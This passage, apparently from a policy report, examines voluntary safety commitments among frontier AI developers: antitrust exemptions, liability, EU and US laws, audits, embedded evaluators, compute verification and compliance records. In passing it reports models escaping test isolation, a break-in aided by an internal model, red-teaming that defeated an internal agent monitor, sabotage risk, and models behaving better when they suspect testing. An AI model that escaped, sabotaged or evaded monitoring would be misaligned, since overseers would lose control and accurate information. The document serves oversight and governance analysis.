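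Most officials and commentators have been sceptical of a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not say how many experts replied, so the panel's answers are better read as arguments than as a survey of expert opinion.

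Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed the most detailed exemption. Under their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could share information and assistance on certain dangers, including weapons, theft by hostile states and loss of control over AI. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI. Before starting such a delay, they would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval.

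The protection would have limits. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its conduct had another purpose. A market leader that benefits when everyone slows down might struggle to prove this. The information-sharing exemption would not permit boycotts, and the other exemption covers only delays and limits on AI, so neither would clearly protect an agreement to boycott unlisted companies. The government could still seek an injunction if it showed that an agreement was likely to increase the overall danger. The notices would also be exempt from public disclosure, so customers might never learn what the companies had agreed to hold back.

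The bill's sponsors introduced it on July 23, but its progress since then is uncertain. In September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, and Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Banks–Schiff text was part of that bill. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the end of November.

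A collective slowdown would probably need an antitrust exemption, though a scheme limited to safety procedures and urgent warnings probably would not. Guidance is not enough for a slowdown because it binds only the agencies that issue it. A letter from the Justice Department could not have stopped the subscribers suing the four developers, since they are private plaintiffs. An existing law on joint research can limit damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government of their project, but it does not make an unlawful agreement lawful.

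### How a voluntary promise can end up in court

A company that joins a scheme may acquire legal duties it did not expect. For example, the participant list might show a developer as compliant on test isolation when its staff have been skipping the check for months.

**Consumer protection.** US law forbids deceptive statements that are likely to matter to customers. The FTC could act if the developer had falsely told customers that it checked every environment, even though no statute required the check. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order, and the company faces penalties if it breaks that order. The FTC would need a specific factual statement, such as "We check every environment before agents run in it," because a claim like "we take safety seriously" is too vague to prove false.

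**Securities law** protects investors in a similar way. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so a false statement about its safety practices could lead to shareholder claims. Shareholders would have to show that the statement was important to investors and, in many cases, that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Courts often dismiss general expressions of commitment as optimism that no reasonable investor would rely on.

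An exchange of promises can be binding under contract law if the parties intend it to be, so the agreement should say whether they do and what a company owes if it breaks the agreement. A deposit is easier to claim than damages, because a competitor would find it hard to prove what a skipped check had cost it. A victim such as Hugging Face could not normally enforce a contract between developers unless they wrote it to benefit outsiders. Customers can avoid these difficulties by putting the minimum practices into their own contracts.

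Negligence law could help the victims, because courts treat an industry's usual precautions as evidence of reasonable care. If most developers check their test environments and one does not, an injured company can cite the difference as evidence of negligence. But joining the agreement does not guarantee a developer protection from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court said that a whole industry might have lagged behind. A developer that followed a weak minimum could be held liable for the same reason.

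All this gives companies a reason to promise less, or to promise it more vaguely. It also makes the specific promises they sign more credible. Organisers should expect lawyers to ask for phrases such as "where practicable", and should refuse that wording in the few practices that matter most.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU has gone furthest in combining a voluntary commitment with legal duties. Its AI Act is strictest with developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. They must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act leaves much of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

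The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs the code. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that refuses to sign has to show this another way. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first list of signatories had about two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Musk's company, then called xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Many of the other signatories were small companies with no model near the frontier.

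The code's main advantage is its legal backing. Meta's refusal did less damage than it would have done to a purely voluntary scheme, because Meta still had to comply with the Act. Signing makes compliance easier to prove, so participants benefit even if customers don't read the list. Public authorities also convened the drafting, so the companies did not have to negotiate the text privately. But no signatory's duty depends on what the others do, so the code is not a reciprocal commitment. It also has the Act's limits. The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, and it may not cover an internal research model like the one that contributed most to the July break-in.

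### American laws that turn promises into duties

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that make some common voluntary promises compulsory for frontier developers. The federal FRONTIER Act would do the same nationwide.

| Law | What it turns into a duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Publishing a safety framework and following it; reporting critical safety incidents | In force since January 1, 2026 |
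| New York's RAISE Act | Publishing safety plans; reporting serious incidents within 72 hours | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | Disclosure and incident reporting, as in the other two states, plus safety audits | Enacted |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Publishing information about models; risk plans; incident reports; review by independent bodies | In House committees; under revision |

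California's law also bars a large frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its own framework. The state's attorney general therefore does not have to rely on general consumer law to bring a case over such a statement.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the state laws cap them at $1 million to $3 million. In the earlier example of a developer with annual sales of $10 billion, skipping a precaution saved about $385 million, more than a hundred times the highest cap. A federal draft from June 2026 would have allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, so a year-long violation could have cost $365 million, close to the amount saved.

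The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, came out of that draft. Companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The dispute is mostly about state law. The original text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she has not released the full text.

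*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will have majorities in both chambers.

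### Do voluntary schemes delay the law or prepare it?

Critics fear that a voluntary scheme gives politicians an excuse to do nothing. The White House Accord lends this fear some support. President Trump described it as self-policing, and its text says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Companies can tell legislators that they already do what a bill would require, and they can make this argument just as easily when the scheme is weak.

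Defenders reply that legislators need a tested practice to copy. Developers began to publish safety frameworks in 2023, sixteen organisations promised at Seoul in 2024 to do so, and California made it a legal duty for large developers in 2025. The voluntary practice did not prevent the law, and it gave the drafters a document they could require. It may also have led them to require what companies were already comfortable doing, rather than what would protect outsiders most.

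The FRONTIER Act is poor evidence for either side. Crowell & Moring find many of the Accord's principles in it, but Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill two months before the companies signed the Accord. The Accord also did not cause the bill's initial slow progress, since Obernolte was already calling the process "frustratingly slow" in mid-September.

A weak federal law could block strong rules more than a voluntary scheme does. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".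 Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, answered that differing state rules can be especially costly for small companies. A voluntary scheme overrides no laws, so legislators remain free to act.

On balance, voluntary schemes seem to influence a law's content more clearly than its timing. The best sign of a participant's intentions is how it responds to a bill that would require the practice it has already promised. OpenAI has said it supports the Obernolte–Trahan framework, but at the time the bill would also have freed the company from stricter state rules. Support for Trahan's revised version would be more convincing. Organisers could make a scheme more useful to legislators by publishing what each practice costs, how often companies fail at it and which wording assessors could not apply. They could also ask participants to promise not to cite their membership as a reason to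 oppose a law with the same requirements. Such a promise would be difficult to enforce, but a company that refused to make it would need to explain why.

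## Checking that participants comply

Somebody has to discover a broken promise or a false claim before a panel can delist the company or a court can punish it. A scheme's organisers therefore have to decide how much evidence of compliance to demand. This can range from the company's own word to evidence that could convince a hostile government, which nobody can yet produce. Better evidence generally costs more and requires the company to reveal more.

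### How likely detection has to be

When protection costs 12 in the two-firm model, a firm saves 2 by breaking its promise. Suppose others detect the breach with probability p and then impose a penalty of F. Breaking the promise does not pay if the expected penalty is larger than the gain, g:

pF > g, so F > g/p

If the gain from breaking a commitment (g) is 2 and the chance of detection (p) is 0.1, the penalty must exceed 20 to deter violations, which is more than the precaution costs. If better evidence raised p to 0.5, any penalty above 4 would be enough.

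The invented developer could save about $385 million by skipping a precaution. By the same formula, the penalty needed to deter it would have to exceed $3.85 billion if the chance of detection were 10%. With a 50% chance, the penalty would have to exceed $770 million, so even a very expensive audit could be worth its cost. But better detection cannot make up for fines as small as those in the new state laws.

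False accusations make cheating harder to deter. Suppose a check has a 10% chance of catching a cheat but also a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a company that complies. Cheating then raises the chance of punishment by only five percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 40 to outweigh a gain of 2 from cheating. With a penalty that large, a company that complies would lose about 2 on average to false accusations and might reasonably refuse to join.

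### Evidence that needs no access

**Self-declaration** is the quickest form of evidence. A company states each year that it follows each practice, and a senior manager signs the statement. This takes only some staff time, so any scheme could start with it immediately. It shows that the company knows the rule and that a particular person has accepted responsibility. But a declaration can be false even when the person signing it is honest. The developers whose models escaped during Irregular's tests believed that the test machines could not reach the internet, and would have declared this in good faith.

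**Published documents**, such as safety frameworks and incident reports, give outsiders more evidence to check. They can compare one version with the next, or a company's account of an accident with the victim's. The cost is still low, but the company chooses what to include. Developers often publish a "system card" that mentions test results when they release a model, but it may give little detail about how testers reached them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

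Researchers can also take **measurements from outside**, as they do for internet routing. Anyone with an ordinary account can test whether a released model refuses dangerous requests. These tests are available now and fairly cheap, but they provide almost no information about internal models. Their results can also be misleading if a company changes its filters after the test or gives different customers different versions.

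### External audits

An external audit gives an independent body access to non-public information. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), describes a basic version in which an outsider assesses whether a company follows its own framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. In a minimum-practice scheme, participants could likewise agree on the practices and have auditors check only whether each company carries them out.

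Homewood and colleagues set out options that differ greatly in strength. In the minimal one, a large accounting firm reads the company's policies and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the most thorough one, accountants and technical specialists also interview staff and examine internal reports, monitoring systems and code. They repeat this every year, and the company publishes a summary and delays some of its work until it complies in key areas. The minimal review would give other participants almost no reason to trust the company, because they would not learn the result.

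Reviewers can be a security risk. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. Companies can reduce this risk by recording which files reviewers open and giving each reviewer only part of the material. Reviews can also improve security, partly because employees sometimes tell an outsider about problems they have not reported to their managers.

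*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI developers (Fortune, January 2026).

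| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What it can still miss | When it might be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between what documents say and what staff do | Now |
| AAL-2 | Several months; internal records, interviews and tests with safeguards removed | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; organised concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
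| AAL-3 | Several years; every model, relevant internal messages and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

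These are estimates from January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. The dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

AAL-1 is probably too weak for checking minimum practices. At that level auditors mostly accept what the company tells them, so they might notice that it had no written rule on test isolation, but not that engineers were ignoring a rule it did have. At AAL-2 they could compare the rule with test records and ask the engineers what happened.

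An audit can also be accurate about everything it covers and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". An auditor might find that a company controls its main product well but never see a research model with fewer safeguards, like the one behind most of the July break-in. Or the company might weaken a filter a week after the auditors leave. To deal with such changes, they propose that each certificate state the conditions it depends on, and lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions change.

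Auditors usually have to work from a sample. Suppose a company ran 1,000 agent tests last year and skipped the isolation check in 10 of them. An auditor who examines 50 tests at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 10. The auditor would need to examine about 260 tests to have a 95% chance.

This calculation assumes that the company hands over a complete list of its tests. An auditor cannot draw a test that is missing from the list, so a dishonest company would do better to leave out the 10 tests than to falsify their records. Auditors can look for gaps by comparing the list with staff messages or bills for computing power. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

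### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can watch some events as they happen, whereas an ordinary audit relies heavily on records of past events. Anthropic says that evaluators with employee-like access can follow a model through its training, see how the company makes decisions and speak directly to staff (ITPro, *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*). They are more likely than ordinary auditors to learn about unwritten habits, such as a team usually skipping a check when it is behind schedule.

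With enough access, they can also find out whether a safeguard works. In October 2026, METR's *Updates* reported on a test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system. They found several new weaknesses, whereas a review of documents would have confirmed only that the system existed.

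Even with employee-like access, the six METR researchers at Anthropic cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the company's models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The exclusion of privileged information could matter for incident notification, since companies often involve lawyers soon after they discover an accident. If Anthropic removes something from METR's findings, METR can object publicly but cannot reveal what was removed.

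Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Bank examiners have a regulator's legal powers behind them and are more numerous. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). That is a good reason not to treat METR's findings as a judgement on the whole company, but six people could still check a short list of practices.

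The cost of embedded evaluation is hard to estimate. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their joint effort, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but much of that money is meant to expand the field's capacity. The method is available today only as a trial. It can also fail if evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff come to trust them too much.

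### Checking the computers

All the methods so far depend partly on people inside the company telling the truth. Technical verification tries to reduce that dependence by drawing evidence from the computers themselves. Most of the research concerns agreements between governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, considers rules for AI projects that use thousands of specialised chips for months. An inspector would have to confirm that the developer had described each declared use of the chips accurately, and that there were no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

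In **compute accounting**, the inspector compares the computing power available with the work the developer reports. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days available over 30 days. If the developer's declared projects add up to 240,000, it must explain the remaining 60,000, which is equivalent to 2,000 chips running all month. The inspector also repeats parts of the declared work, because a developer could hide a secret training run by exaggerating the size of its other projects.

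In **hardware attestation**, a chip records which software it has loaded and signs the record with a secret key stored inside it. An inspector can then check that the signature is valid and that the software is on an approved list. The method fails if someone has extracted the key or if the manufacturer built in a secret way around the protection. It also does not cover chips that the inspector does not know about.

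Baker and colleagues describe six separate sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence services. Each source could in principle be enough alone if governments developed it fully, and using several would make cheating harder. But the technical ones have unsolved problems, and a determined state could probably get around them today. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

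*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on three narrow tasks: finding the relevant computers, confirming that known ones are not doing a large training run, and confirming that test results are authentic. It uses limits on computing power partly because a rule such as "develop AI only when it is safe" is still too hard to define.

This research has a limited but important use for minimum practices. Auditors could use a chip's records to establish which tests took place, giving them a complete list from which to draw their sample. The records cannot show that somebody inspected the network before a test.

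Confidentiality is an obstacle because a developer wants to keep its model secret and an evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret so that the developer cannot train the model to pass them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to protect both. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that runs tests inside a protected part of a chip, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials involved only small systems not in commercial use.

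### What each practice needs

Organisers can require different evidence for different practices. The table shows what each kind of evidence could establish for four of them.

| Practice | The company's word and documents | Observation from outside | An auditor or embedded evaluator | Technical verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test isolation | The company has a rule and believes its staff follow it | Nothing until an agent escapes | Samples the records and tries to reach the internet from inside | Could reveal tests missing from the records |
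| Incident notification | The dates the company gives | Victims and other developers know when they received notice | Compares notices with internal alarms and messages | Tamper-evident logs could fix the time of the first alarm |
| Weight security | The level the company claims | Very little until a stolen copy appears | Tries to break in and checks who has access | Could confirm which machines hold the weights |
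| Internal monitoring | A description of the system | Almost nothing | Stages misbehaviour and sees who responds, and how soon | Could reveal models running outside the monitoring system |

Incident notification is the easiest of the four to check, because the people who should receive a notice know whether it came. Self-reports may be enough if victims can complain to the scheme's panel. But neither self-reports nor complaints will reveal an incident that the company hides and the victim never notices, so auditors should still occasionally review internal alarms.

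Checking isolation and internal monitoring requires someone inside the company. An auditor can check isolation by visiting several times a year and examining a sample of tests. Monitoring is harder to check because a company may have an excellent system whose alerts nobody acts on. An unannounced exercise would test the staff's response as well as the software.

Checks on the security of model weights should be at least as demanding as the commitment they verify. An audit could reasonably confirm that a company keeps out ordinary criminals, but a small team's failure to break in is little evidence that the company could withstand a foreign intelligence service.

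### How independent the evaluators are

Evaluators depend on developers for access and usually for time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release, but received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR, which reported the case, also quoted Dave Kasten of Palisade Research as saying that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

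Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power, and that only a legal requirement would change this. METR's conditions have improved somewhat without one. METR said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not count as auditing, because confidentiality agreements covered all of it and METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found (*Clarifying METR's auditing role*). By May 2026, the companies in a later METR project had no right to approve its industry-wide report, though METR still warned in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the project did not provide robust accountability. At Anthropic, METR can now publish without the company's approval. But METR negotiated each of these rights, and another evaluator may not get them.

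Auditors can also depend financially on the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as examples of what can happen when an auditor earns much of its income from a few large clients. A fee that does not depend on the result solves only part of the problem, since the auditor may still hope to be hired again. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

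METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but uses computing credits from AI companies, according to its *Featured Research*. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of these companies. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field with a few dozen organisations, because people who know enough to evaluate a frontier developer have often worked with or for one.

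None of this proves that evaluators soften their findings. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But it also suspected that similar behaviours had gone undetected, a finding Anthropic probably did not want. Outsiders cannot tell from one such report what an evaluator left out, so a scheme still needs safeguards against pressure on evaluators.

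Unlike a company acting alone, developers in a shared scheme can pool their audit fees and let the independent panel assign the auditors. If six developers each need an audit costing $1 million, they can pay a total of $6 million into a common fund, in proportion to their revenue. A developer could not then punish a critical auditor by taking its business elsewhere. The panel could also use one standard contract that guarantees auditors 20 business days, private interviews with staff and the right to publish.

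### What tests of models cannot establish

Even a fully independent evaluator has to work with immature methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that results are less reliable for systems of several interacting agents than for a single model.

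Models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models do not suspect that anyone is watching. Mallen is less pessimistic, and thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not cheating on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

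These problems affect some promises much more than others. Ordinary records and interviews can confirm that a person did something, such as check the network before a test, but no existing test can confirm that a model will not try to escape in the future. This is a good reason to write minimum practices as actions, although a company can carry out every action on the list and still have a dangerous model.

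### Whether unverified promises are empty

Advocates of verification sometimes argue that a promise is worthless if nobody can check it. The argument has four steps:

1. A precaution costs money or time, so a company gains by secretly dropping it.
2. Other companies cannot see whether it has done so.
3. A company that expects no consequences will drop the precaution whenever this is profitable.
4. The other companies know all this, so the promise gives them no reason to take precautions of their own.

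The deterrence formula supports this argument, because no penalty can deter violations if the probability of detection is zero. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about governments, which may refuse to limit their AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because limiting it alone could put them at a disadvantage.

However, the second step is too strong. Some failures come to light on their own, as when Hugging Face discovered the July break-in, and a victim's evidence can lead investigators back to the developer responsible. Developers also share testers and suppliers and hire one another's staff, so each gradually learns something about how the others behave. A company that expects to deal with the others for years has to consider what they may eventually find out.

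Employees are another source of evidence. Suppose 50 people know that their company is skipping a required check, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 39%, so a penalty of just over 5 would deter a breach that gains 2. If only five people know, the chance falls to about 5% and the penalty must exceed 40. A whistleblower programme is therefore better at exposing breaches that many employees know about than those known only to a few senior managers. Without a safe way to report and protection against dismissal, each person's chance of reporting may be lower than 1%.

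The third step fails for some precautions that demand little of a company. Each company would rather keep these precautions as long as it expects the others to do the same, so it needs some assurance that they will, but not proof.

These replies are convincing for promises about cheap precautions and about failures that show up quickly. The critics are largely right about promises to take expensive precautions that only a few people can observe, and about cases where the first visible sign of failure is something irreversible, such as the appearance of a stolen model.

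### Minimum practices and verification compared

The table compares a minimum-practice scheme based on self-reports with one that requires strong verification from the start. The two differ most in how soon they can begin and how much distrust they can withstand.

| | Minimum practices with self-reports | Scheme based on verification |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can start within weeks of an agreement | Needs months for serious audits and probably years for technical methods |
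| Reach | Any company willing to sign, and almost any kind of conduct | Only companies that accept inspection; technical methods cover mainly very large computing projects |
| Confidentiality | Companies reveal little | Inspectors see secrets, or need technology that protects them |
| Resistance to cheating | Low when a breach is easy to hide | Potentially high, but limited by access and untested technology |
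| Usefulness between hostile states | Slight, except for contacts and warnings | Much greater, once the technology works |

Verification is not always the better choice. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power in the hands of whoever does the checking. It also cannot make a badly chosen rule effective. Inspectors might prove that every developer stayed below a limit on computing power, even if that limit did nothing to prevent accidents.

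Self-reports are weakest between hostile states. American companies share customers, staff and courts, which can expose a lapse. Chinese and American developers share far fewer of these, and each government may suspect the other of helping to hide violations. Brundage and colleagues think that verifying cooperation between the two countries on basic safety standards may eventually require AAL-4, which was not feasible when they wrote.

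### Starting with promises and adding checks

Organisers can begin with self-reports and require stronger evidence over time, as long as participants agree to the later steps when they join. In the first month, each company could declare that it complies, name a contact and open a confidential channel for employees. Within a year, auditors could examine test isolation and incident notification at every company. Embedded evaluators could then start work at the developers with the most capable models, where undocumented decisions do the most damage.

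Auditing every practice all the time would be expensive, but random audits can achieve much of the same deterrence. Suppose six developers have each accepted four practices, and each quarter the panel audits six of the 24 developer-practice pairs at random instead of all 24. Each pair then has a 25% chance of being audited. If an audit finds an existing breach 80% of the time, the chance of detection is 20% a quarter. A breach would then be unprofitable on average if the penalty were more than five times the developer's quarterly gain from it.

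Developers could reasonably promise isolation now and accept audits later, because a developer that cheated in the meantime would gain little and most accidents would be recoverable. However, an agreement to stop training above a certain level of capability should wait until there is a working way to verify it, because a developer that secretly continued could gain a decisive lead before the others noticed.

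A voluntary scheme could also help develop the technical methods. Baker and colleagues suggest voluntary corporate commitments as one way to run pilot programmes. Developers could, for instance, let auditors compare their computing records with their lists of agent tests. Auditors would find tests missing from the lists, and engineers would learn how well compute accounting works before two governments had to rely on it.

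## How far AI companies kept earlier commitments

AI companies have made voluntary safety promises since 2023, and researchers have checked whether they kept them. Companies mostly did what was cheap and easy to see, such as publishing a document. There is much less evidence that they did expensive work, such as protecting model weights.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

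The commitments were narrower than their headings. In the September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the company's best existing one. The promise to test for dangers such as hacking ability applied to major public releases, so it would not have covered the internal model behind most of the July 2026 break-in.

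Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had done what they promised. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. For example, the promise on model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Two researchers each scored every company independently, counting only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

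| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, using both staff and outsiders | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Publish reports on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
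| Develop AI that helps with society's greatest problems | 35% |

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off date.

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. Signing early does not seem to explain the gap. The six early signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, but the seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average.

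Wang and colleagues give two figures for model-weight security, 17% in their summary and 22.9% later on. The 17% figure is probably right, because the higher one includes a perfect score for Palantir, which they also list among the 11 companies that scored zero.

A score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence. The company may have protected its weights well without saying so, since describing a defence can help attackers. Some signatories developed few models of their own and had little to protect. But five companies disclosed something, and at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have said more without much risk.

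High scores can also mislead. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they automatically passed most of the indicators on AI-generated content. The other half still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment. OpenAI got full marks for sharing information, partly because it had agreed to let a US government institute test its models. Yet in a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

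On the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) rated their progress on testing as good but said that information sharing needed more work. Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated". Wang and colleagues did not use the companies' own assessments, but they still relied on the facts that companies chose to publish.

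### The 2024 Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments included a promise that was much easier to check. Each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four more joined later. The deadline was February 10, 2025, according to the *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency.

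| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a detailed policy before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published after the summit, apparently on time | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Published late | Nvidia, xAI |
| Published something more limited | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

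Twelve of the 20 companies eventually published a framework, according to METR's public list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document deals with AI that runs on its devices. Nvidia had still published nothing when METR compiled an earlier version of the list.

xAI shows how a company can technically publish a framework without keeping to it. It had only a draft at the deadline and did not release a final version until August 2025. The draft set specific limits on what a model could do before xAI would need stronger safeguards. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits for hacking ability, and the final version a month later no longer contained them. This account comes from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, who add that xAI released Grok 4 without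 a report on its test results, although its framework had promised to share them.

Some observers judged the companies more harshly than the number of published documents would suggest. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept the promise. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI, although Meta and xAI had published something.

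By June 2026, more than a year after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had still not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mistral had signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to give regulators a framework, but at Seoul it had promised to publish one. The institute also listed the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still being put into practice. Anthropic said it had fully implemented most of its policies and safeguards, and Meta's status was the same, but neither claim is equivalent to an outside audit.

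### How good the frameworks are

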